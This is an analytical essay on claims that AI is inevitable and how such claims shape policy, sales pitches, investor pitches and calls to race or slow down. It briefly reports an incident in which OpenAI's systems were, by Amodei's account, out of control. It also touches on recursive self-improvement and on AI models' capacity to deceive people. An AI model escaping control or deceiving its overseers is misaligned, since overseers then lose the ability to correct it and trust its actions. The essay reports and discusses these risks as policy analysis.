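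*AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024) has the same problem with a much larger collection of more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs, scholarly writing and news coverage. It reports that supporters and critics alike describe AI as unstoppable, often adding that if "we" don't build it, an enemy will. But it doesn't explain how the items were selected or say how many of them make the claim. The paper traces the story of technological progress back to the European conquest of the Americas and ends with an appeal for "AI abolition", so a published sample and a count would have been especially useful.

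*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the most transparent of the company studies. Pérez-Urbina searched for articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017 by 19 executives and investors, and found 32. He selected two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject and coded them sentence by sentence for "techno-supremacy", by which he means excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Each text's score is the number of sentences supporting this doctrine per 1,000 words minus the number opposing it, with the more important kinds of sentence counting double.

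Pérez-Urbina found that ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Some of the ten may not claim inevitability, because his code for the second idea covers anyone who calls technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Someone can believe that vaccines were the main cause of longer lives without believing that vaccines were inevitable.

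The scoring also subtracts one point for admitting a risk and adds two for proposing a technical solution. A carmaker's text with one sentence conceding that crashes kill people and another proposing seat belts would therefore be classed as techno-supremacist. Pérez-Urbina says the scores are rough guides for closer reading, and they are more useful for ranking texts than for judging any one of them.

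The ranking shows that AI executives disagree about the doctrine. Two essays by the investor Marc Andreessen almost entirely support it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy strongly oppose it. Essays from 2024 by Amodei and by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI are very optimistic, but they propose safeguards beyond technology and challenge the idea that technology inevitably brings progress.

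Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Google's Sundar Pichai, for instance, went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025. These shifts could be failures of the change test, but they could also reflect AI's great improvement in those years, growing competition and political pressure, or, as Pérez-Urbina warns, a different audience. Two texts per person are too few to separate these explanations.

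### National strategies

China, the United States, France and Germany have told a similar story about AI despite their political differences. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared 14 official documents from the four countries through close reading and thematic grouping, and found the same sequence of claims in each. The governments describe AI as a historic revolution already under way, then warn that a country that falls behind will lose prosperity and security, and finally argue that national leaders must step in because the outcome is uncertain.

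Bareis and Katzenbach call the last step "somewhat inconsistent", because a force that sweeps over society seems to leave leaders nothing to decide. But the inconsistency arises only where a document presents AI's effects, as well as its arrival, as inevitable. A government can consistently hold that AI will arrive whatever it does and that its own choices will determine who benefits.

Some of the paper's examples are also not inevitability claims. It quotes a Pentagon strategy warning that "failure to adopt AI" would leave the country with outdated defences and a lower standard of living. That warning only makes sense if the United States could refuse AI, and it is meant to make refusing look foolish. China's plan says that AI will profoundly change human society, which is a claim about the size of the effects and leaves open whether anyone could prevent them. These documents mostly argue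 that AI is necessary, which the paper tends to treat as another route to inevitability.

All four governments said that AI was coming, but their policies differed. Germany emphasized manufacturing and ethical commitments, and France emphasized health, the environment and a humanist mission. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry. China planned to use AI to monitor society and keep it stable. The belief that AI was coming therefore did little to determine which policies a government adopted. It probably did more to make those policies look urgent and worth funding, and Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this funding helps bring about the future the documents describe.

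The similarity between the strategies is partly a result of the sample, which included only papers that governments had labelled as AI strategies. A government that thinks AI is optional or overrated has little reason to write one. A sample of general budget or industrial plans, some of which might barely mention AI, would have been a better test of whether governments think AI is inevitable.

### The same charge against three camps

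Most of these studies look for determinism among companies and governments. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also looks for it among the industry's critics. It compares three texts: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity; Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological growth; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on technology's harms to marginalized people. The paper concludes that each text presents the future as fixed unless people follow its advice.

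The word "unless" makes a large difference because it implies that people can change the outcome, whereas a fatalist would see no point in following advice on how to change it. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development. DAIR says people can refuse to build harmful systems, and Andreessen thinks regulators could ruin the prosperity he expects. All three believe choices matter, so by a strict definition none of them claims the outcome is inevitable.

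According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, in each of the three texts only one thing could change the outcome: drastic global coordination for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and grassroots resistance for DAIR. If their account is right, this is a fair criticism. Each side should have to show why the other remedies would fail and why a milder version of its own would not be enough.

Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the idea of determinism most loosely to law. They find "a subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act because it sorts uses of AI into risk classes in advance. Such a law assumes that officials can predict some harms, which is a different question from whether AI is inevitable. They also write that critical scholarship suggests governance is futile, but in the next sentence they say it favours regulation and helped to inform the AI Act. They use only one text for each camp, so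 they can show that such arguments exist but not how common they are.

### Unstoppable yet fragile

Leach ends by pointing out that industry representatives seem to contradict themselves. They say that AI is inevitable, but also suggest it is so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would make it stagnate.

Some of the industry's apparent contradictions arise because different people made the conflicting statements, though others are harder to resolve. In the 2023 hearings, the plainest warning about "hindering innovation" came from Christina Montgomery of IBM, while the genie remark came from Dally. Dally also said that Congress should be careful to preserve the American lead, but this is compatible with his genie remark, which was about whether the technology will spread, not who will be ahead.

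| First statement | Second statement | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, somewhere, will build advanced AI. | This law would let another country lead. | Yes |
| Someone, somewhere, will build advanced AI. | This law would hurt small American companies. | Yes |
| No American law can change when advanced AI arrives. | This law would slow the leading American companies. | Only if someone else would finish just as soon |
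| No law can slow AI. | This law would slow AI. | No |

Companies mostly make claims of the first two kinds. In a 2025 policy paper quoted by Nieborg and colleagues, OpenAI said that about $175 billion was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to projects backed by China if the United States didn't attract it. This is consistent with the claim that AI is inevitable, but not with the claim that regulation is futile, because it assumes that American rules can affect where the money goes, and such rules can have other effects too.

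Someone who objects that a rule would lose a country the race for a technology is claiming that the rule would delay the country's companies by more than their lead, but speakers rarely give either number. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead of their nearest rival, whose pace doesn't change. If a testing rule delays them by six months, they still finish first, and the world gets the technology six months later. If the rule delays them by 18 months, the rival finishes first, and the world gets the technology 12 months later.

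Altman has moved towards opposing almost any delay. In May 2023, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, he proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, and mandatory tests before a model's release. At another Senate hearing two years later, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and asked for regulation "that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model and a new administration had rejected its predecessor's emphasis on safety. His evidence, his company's interests and his audience had all changed, so the change test can't show which of them changed his position. But a committee could reasonably ask him why the kind of testing he once proposed had become disastrous.

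Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at the same hearing that the most important factor in the race with China was whose technology the rest of the world adopts. If he is right, some rules might even help, since foreign hospitals and banks may prefer a system that independent testers have approved.

### Whether the language changes minds or laws

It is unclear whether the inevitability claims in these studies changed any votes, even if all of them were real and deliberate. Discourse studies examine what people said, but to show an effect, researchers would need to know what listeners would have done without hearing the claims. Pérez-Urbina says his study can't measure social effects, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

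It is easy to assume too much about the industry's influence on the Senate hearings. Leach argues that senators took up the industry's understandings of AI, and quotes Dally's genie metaphor just before Booker's. But Booker spoke first, in May 2023, and Dally spoke in September. Booker may have picked up the phrase from someone else in the industry, or he may just have known a very old metaphor. The failure of the licensing proposal also doesn't show that inevitability claims caused it, because most bills in Congress fail anyway.

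Leach also assumes that AI models copy their training material and don't really learn, and therefore treats the industry's forecasts of what AI will do as part of the misunderstanding. AI's later progress suggests that some of the senators' beliefs in 2023 were reasonable forecasts. An analyst who assumes that a belief is false will look for whoever planted it, and may overlook the possibility that people hold it because the evidence supports it.

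Survey experiments, which show different messages to randomly chosen groups, have found that the way people hear about AI can affect the policies they support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults that tested messages about biased AI systems. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how wording and pictures affect opinions on developing, funding and banning AI. None of these experiments isolates the effect of claiming that AI is inevitable, and if one that does exists, it is not well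 known.

Opinion surveys weakly suggest that claims that AI is inevitable have not turned the public against regulating it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, people rated different designs for AI regulation on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint. Support might have been higher if nobody had called AI unstoppable. But such claims may also increase support, since people who are sure that something powerful is coming may want rules for it, as Booker did.

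An experiment could test, at fairly low cost, whether inevitability claims change public attitudes to AI regulation. One group would read that advanced AI will arrive whatever Congress does, another would read that it will arrive if companies keep choosing to build it, and a third would read nothing. Each group would then be asked whether they support a licensing law and whether they think it would work. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of five percentage points. Legislators are harder to study because there are few of them and they hear from lobbyists, donors and voters at once. Researchers could interview their staff and compare successive drafts of a bill to see whether a provision disappeared after someone argued that it was futile.

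## Inevitability as a way to sell AI

Companies also make inevitability claims to customers and investors. The usual sales pitch is that AI will transform an industry, so companies in it must adopt AI now or be left behind. Security firms use a similar pitch when they tell customers that a breach is inevitable.

### Adopt now or be left behind

The pitch has four steps:

1. AI will transform the industry.
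2. Companies that don't use AI will lose business to companies that do.
3. This company must therefore buy now, before its rivals get too far ahead.
4. Anyone at the company who objects must show that AI won't matter.

The first step is a forecast about a whole market, and it may well be true. The second infers that an individual buyer will lose out, which doesn't follow. Online shopping transformed retail, but many shops lost money on their early websites. The third step makes a careful trial look like a dangerous delay. The fourth shifts the burden of proof, which normally falls on whoever wants to spend the money, so that the person who declines has to disprove a forecast about the next decade instead of the buyer having to show that the purchase is worth its price.

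Several technology leaders made versions of this pitch in 2025. In his April letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that companies that didn't plan to use AI models in their services for customers "will not be competitive". Amazon rents out AI models and computing power, and Jassy was also explaining why it was spending so much on them. In May, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told a conference in Los Angeles that people would lose their jobs to "someone who uses AI" rather than to AI itself. Altman's milder claim in *The Gentle Singularity*, in June, was that experts would probably remain much better than novices "as long as they embrace the new tools".

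Whether a company should hurry depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose an AI system costs $500,000 a year on a three-year contract, with a 40 percent chance of bringing in $1 million a year and a 60 percent chance of bringing in nothing. Signing now loses $300,000 on average. A six-month trial costing $50,000 would show whether the system works, and the company could then buy it for the remaining two and a half years or walk away. This gains $450,000 on average. Signing now is better only if delaying a working system by six months would cause about $1.9 million in lasting damage on top of the profit lost during the trial, for example by driving away customers who never return. A seller who says "now or never" is claiming that the damage would be at least that large, and should have to give evidence for it.

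Sometimes the damage is that large. If every rival uses AI to cut prices, a company that refuses may lose its customers. The rivals still make no extra profit, because the savings go to customers. A company can therefore need AI without gaining from it, much as the societies Dafoe describes had to adopt technologies that none of them wanted.

### The version for investors

AI companies tell investors that a huge future market justifies heavy spending today. Companies preparing to sell shares to the public often estimate their total addressable market, the annual revenue they would earn if they captured the whole market. In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors that its market exceeded $30 trillion. Anthropic had not published the figure, and the newspaper's sources said the numbers could change.

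For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had $2.4 trillion in revenue the year before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (2026). Anthropic reportedly got its much larger number by counting the work that AI could do, rather than what companies spend on software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, puts the world's annual output at $120 trillion. Roughly half of that goes to workers, so $30 trillion would be about half of what the world pays for labour.

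One problem with the estimate is that it counts the value of work rather than what an AI company can charge for doing it. If an accountant charges $1,000 for a report that AI can write for $50, the estimate counts $1,000 but the AI company earns $50, or less if a competitor offers to do it for $20. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, expects cheaper open-source systems to put this kind of pressure on Anthropic. One investment newsletter writer made a weaker objection, calling the estimate absurd because it nearly equals the annual output of the United States, but Anthropic can sell to the rest of the world too.

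The $30 trillion figure also does little to support Anthropic's forecasts. The company reportedly projected up to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, which is less than 1 percent of the claimed market. Even if the market were a tenth as large, Anthropic would need less than 7 percent of it, and the forecast would be about as believable. The figure is more useful for persuasion. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*, reported that the company was expected to use the figure to argue for a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure. Brunicki said professional investors would build their own financial models, while small investors were more likely to take the number literally.

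Other companies have made similar claims. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the miles people travel by private car and public transport. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion in 2026, of which $26.5 trillion came from AI. The Next Web pointed out that SpaceX shares were trading at around their offering price by late August, though three months of trading is weak evidence about a forecast of this kind.

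Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made the company's finances public on October 26. Many of its customers pay by usage and make no further commitment, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, but its own contracts for computing power last for years and require minimum payments. An investor she quotes put these commitments at $637 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than nine years of revenue, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

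Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to "close the loop", meaning use AI to build better AI. The company was making the left-behind argument about itself. By November it was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, roughly half of what newspapers had reported in August. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) described investors as worried about spending, debt and profits.

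### How promises lead to more promises

Sociologists described this pattern long before the AI boom. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente showed how a promise can become a requirement. Researchers say that a technology could do something valuable, and sponsors give them money and time to develop it. Other people then make plans that depend on it, so the researchers have to deliver. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as "performative", meaning that they attract money, give people roles and coordinate their work as well as describe a future.

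The promise of a vast market helped Anthropic raise money, and the prospect of growth led it to sign computing contracts that it can pay for only if the growth arrives. If sales disappoint, the company will have to cut its plans or persuade investors that the growth is still coming. One company's promises can also support another's valuation. According to a report carried by Euronext, Palantir and SpaceX were among the companies being considered as reference points for valuing Anthropic. Palantir's shares traded at 53 times its expected revenue for the year and SpaceX's at about 42 times, so both prices already depended on hopes of rapid growth.

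The promises may still be true. Moore's law is a standard example in this research. Chipmakers treated the forecast as a schedule, invested to meet it, and mostly did so for decades. Van Lente's cycle describes both successes and bubbles, and an investor can't use it to tell in advance which one she is looking at.

The people making the promises may also believe them. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it would be "very unfortunate" if his company misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but he thought being too slow was the greater risk. He had accepted the argument about being left behind and was spending enormous sums of shareholders' money because of it.

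Borup and colleagues also discuss what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough. People who work directly on a technology know its weaknesses, and outsiders who dislike it doubt it, so the most confident people are often those in between, who are committed to the technology but don't build it. Managers who choose AI systems are often in this group, as are many of the consultants who advise them.

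### Critics who call it all a sales pitch

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. On this view, even warnings help advertise AI, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) similarly says that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

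The argument is partly right, since a frightening product can also sound impressive. But many of the people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, and a company's interest in a warning doesn't make it false. Anthropic's prospectus also fits the theory poorly. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down. If companies talked about extinction mainly to attract investors, a document meant to raise money from them would probably include more of it. Fried took the same filing as a sign that the company wants every investor to know about existential risks, but securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose risks anyway.

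Critics who accuse pessimists of selling something don't always hold optimists to the same standard. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes that everyone who says humanity is doomed "is selling you something", then announces that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving. That prediction can be a sales pitch too. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) has a better target when it says that many of Altman's statements sound like "pitches". But it overstates the case when it says his essay treats AI as "all upside", since Altman also warns that a small misalignment, repeated across hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of harm.

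### Whether buyers gained

The sellers have been right that the AI market would grow, and revenue and use have risen faster than most forecasters expected. According to Nolan, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Nearly 2,000 customers now pay it at least $1 million a year. Many customers pay by usage and could stop, so their continued spending is some evidence that they find the product useful. It is weaker evidence that they profit from it, because a company that fears falling behind will also keep paying.

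Studies have found that AI makes some workers faster and others slower. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. The research organization METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Staff impressions are therefore not a reliable way for buyers to judge whether AI saves time.

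The METR result is out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. This made the new estimates unreliable, though they pointed towards a speed-up.

Gains for whole companies are harder to find. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that about 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The consulting firm PwC published a survey of 4,454 chief executives in January 2026, in which 56 percent said AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and 12 percent said it had brought both.

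These surveys rely on executives' own judgements and average over companies that use AI heavily and companies that barely use it. They also mostly predate the much stronger systems of 2026. New technologies often take years to raise profits, because companies have to reorganize their work first. The results show that a company could have waited until 2026 without falling behind most of its competitors on these measures, but given these limitations, they don't show that buying AI was a mistake.

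### Whether fear drove the purchases

Many executives admit that fear of falling behind influences what they buy. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 percent said that this risk led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The executives surveyed also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI and advice about it, so it had little reason to exaggerate the disappointment. However, the question about fear covered "some technologies", not only AI, and the survey can't show how many purchases the executives would have made without the fear. It also doesn't show that salespeople caused the fear, since watching a competitor succeed can have the same effect.

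Pressure to use AI can continue inside a company after it buys the tools. According to PJ Media (2026), an opinion site citing *Fortune*'s reporting, Uber used up its annual budget for Anthropic's Claude in four months after ranking teams by how much they used AI tools. A ranking like this rewards employees for spending money, whether or not their work improves. Uber could have compared the time or cost of finished projects instead, though this is much harder to measure.

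### When selling the future becomes deception

American law gives sellers broad freedom to make predictions. A claim like "AI will transform retail" is too vague for a court to test, and a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not usually fraud. Sellers risk liability when they misstate what a product does now or promise specific results without evidence.

In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI that it said could replace human sales staff. The commission alleged that the company made false claims about how much buyers would earn and failed to honour its refund guarantees, and that some small businesses lost as much as $250,000. The complaint concerned what these customers would get for their money and didn't depend on whether AI would eventually replace sales staff.

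Investors have similar protection. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The charges concern what Saniger said the app could already do, although automated shopping may well have been coming.

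Market estimates are harder to challenge because they are partly opinion. Congress gave companies whose shares already trade special legal protection for forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue merely because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that claims a $30 trillion market and explains that it counted the value of human work therefore faces much less legal risk than one that lets investors think customers already spend that much on software.

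## Inevitability in calls to prepare, to race and to slow down

People who agree that advanced AI is coming disagree about what to do. Some want to prepare workers for it, some want to build it before China does, and some run companies that build it because they expect to be more careful than anyone else. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies said they wanted to slow down. Each of these policies depends on a premise beyond "it is coming", and that extra premise is usually easier to dispute.

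### Preparing society

The simplest argument is that a society should prepare for whatever it can't prevent. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks AI may permanently destroy many jobs, so he proposes better data on job losses, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If the losses prove large and permanent, he would add long-term income support.

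Calls to prepare also assume that preparations made now will suit the AI that arrives. They may not, but a government can reduce that risk by making them conditional. For example, a law could start income support only when unemployment passes a set level, so it would cost little if AI turned out less capable than expected.

The case for preparing holds even if AI is not inevitable. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a 30 percent chance of mass unemployment would be reason enough to plan for it. Calling AI inevitable may weaken the case, because it makes delay look impossible, and delay would give slow legislatures more time to prepare.

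### Winning the race

The race argument is that if advanced AI is coming anyway, what matters is who gets it first. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power between nations. In June, Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

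This supports racing only if the rival would keep going whatever America did, would use AI against other countries as well as its own people, and couldn't catch up soon after losing. It also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, because if nobody can, coming first only determines which country has the accident.

The policies that go with the race argument also show that AI's timing depends on human decisions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If a government can delay another country's AI development by withholding chips, AI isn't bound to arrive on any particular date. The same reasoning should also apply to American companies, which depend on the same chips.

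### Building it first, but carefully

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, why Anthropic's founders started a company to build AI even though they feared it. Their strategy is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and others adopt them. Such a company also attracts good staff, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

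This argument holds only if others would build AI anyway and the company's good example reduces the danger more than competing increases it. Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for a leading company, being ahead also accelerates the field.

Suppose that without Anthropic, powerful AI would arrive in four years with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Suppose also that Anthropic's example makes every company more careful, which cuts the risk by a quarter, to 15 percent, but that its competition brings the arrival forward by a year. If losing that year of preparation raises the risk by a third, the risk returns to 20 percent, and Anthropic's only net effect is that powerful AI arrives sooner. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the AI companies.

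Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that pulling other companies up to Anthropic's safety standards is worth a faster race, because he thinks even those standards are far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

### Amodei's four essays

In 2026, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding a slower pace. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" and the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" the technology "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the formula is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing, and its creation was "probably inevitable" once people had invented the transistor. He argues that if one company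 held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop.

The remark about the transistor is technological determinism, but the rest of his argument is about incentives, and it allows for some slowing down. He thought democracies could keep chips from autocracies for a few years and "spend" the time gained on building AI more carefully. He called this a path to "slight moderation".

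In June Amodei asked for binding rules. He explained that Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed the important ones. Now he wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He thought harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

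Three months later he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And an incident that summer involving OpenAI's systems and the AI company Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable system, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

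1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult.
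3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

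He is probably right about the technical research, but lawmakers could have used a pause to set up a regulator, which doesn't require a powerful model to experiment on. The September essay itself says that society needs more time for public deliberation, and in June he had complained that policy was at least a year behind. The best defense of his position is that an early pause might have used up some of America's lead, leaving less of it to use in 2026.

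In November he proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether evidence or interests changed his mind

Amodei's January and September essays differ less than they first appear to. Both treat the lead over China as time that democracies can use for safety, and neither says that companies can slow down as much as they like. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes the September essay's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

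But Amodei did reverse himself on slowing substantially. In January he thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. An extra year or two would roughly double that time, which is a substantial slowdown.

One explanation is that the evidence changed. AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is a crude measure of progress, but the direction is clear. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, assesses an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace development, and finds empirical support for the letter's claim of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

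This evidence better explains why Amodei would want to slow down than why he came to think it was possible. In January he argued that rivals wouldn't stop, and an accident at an American company doesn't make China's government any more cooperative. His two positions are most consistent if greater danger makes each month of safety work more valuable, which would justify giving up more of the lead.

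The other explanation is that Amodei's interests changed. By September Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and ten weeks from selling shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone down can help the leading company by making it harder for rivals to overtake it. Caution is also good for the brand. But the offering also gave Anthropic a reason to keep quiet, because investors were paying for fast growth and Amodei was promising to slow some of it.

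OpenAI took the same position as Anthropic while putting off its own share offering, so Anthropic's move toward the stock market is a poor explanation of the main change, though it may have affected the timing or the wording. According to Berkowitz, on the day Amodei published his September essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed pacing, and an interview appeared in which he said his company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

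The comparison can't rule out that both companies were trying to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, voters were frightened, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid such a crackdown. Amodei had warned about AI when it was politically unpopular to do so, which counts in favour of his sincerity, but his requests became bolder as the public became more worried. A sincere campaigner would also ask for more once there was a chance of getting it, so the change test can't show whether he was sincere.

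### Karpf's criticism

Dave Karpf, who studied the failed predictions of human cloning, says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He believes Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." In Karpf's view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them as soon as they get in its way.

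Karpf is most convincing on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators with the same skills will either take similar salaries from people invested in the company or earn much less and eventually apply to work there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

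He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the June essay, Amodei asks for a government power to block releases, and in the September essay he asks governments to make evaluators compulsory. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz reports, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than a federal one in most areas, and that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to get ahead of its competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

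Karpf makes a kind of inevitability claim himself. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), published two days before Amodei's essay, he wrote that the industry has neither the will nor the means to limit its own harms, and that sensible AI governance is "never going to come" from the Trump administration. He hopes instead that fights over data centres and the bursting of a financial bubble will slow the industry down. His prediction about the industry applies only if it is "left to its own devices", so it allows for regulation to change the future. His prediction about the administration is unconditional and looks too confident. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, although advocating such steps is much easier than enforcing them.

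### Agreement from rivals, suspicion from Washington

Three of Amodei's competitors supported him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In 2023, Musk had both signed an open letter calling for a pause and founded an AI company, so his agreement alone was weak evidence that anyone would slow down.

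Altman's position changed even more than Amodei's. In 2025 he asked the Senate for regulation that would not slow his company down. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he later said that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

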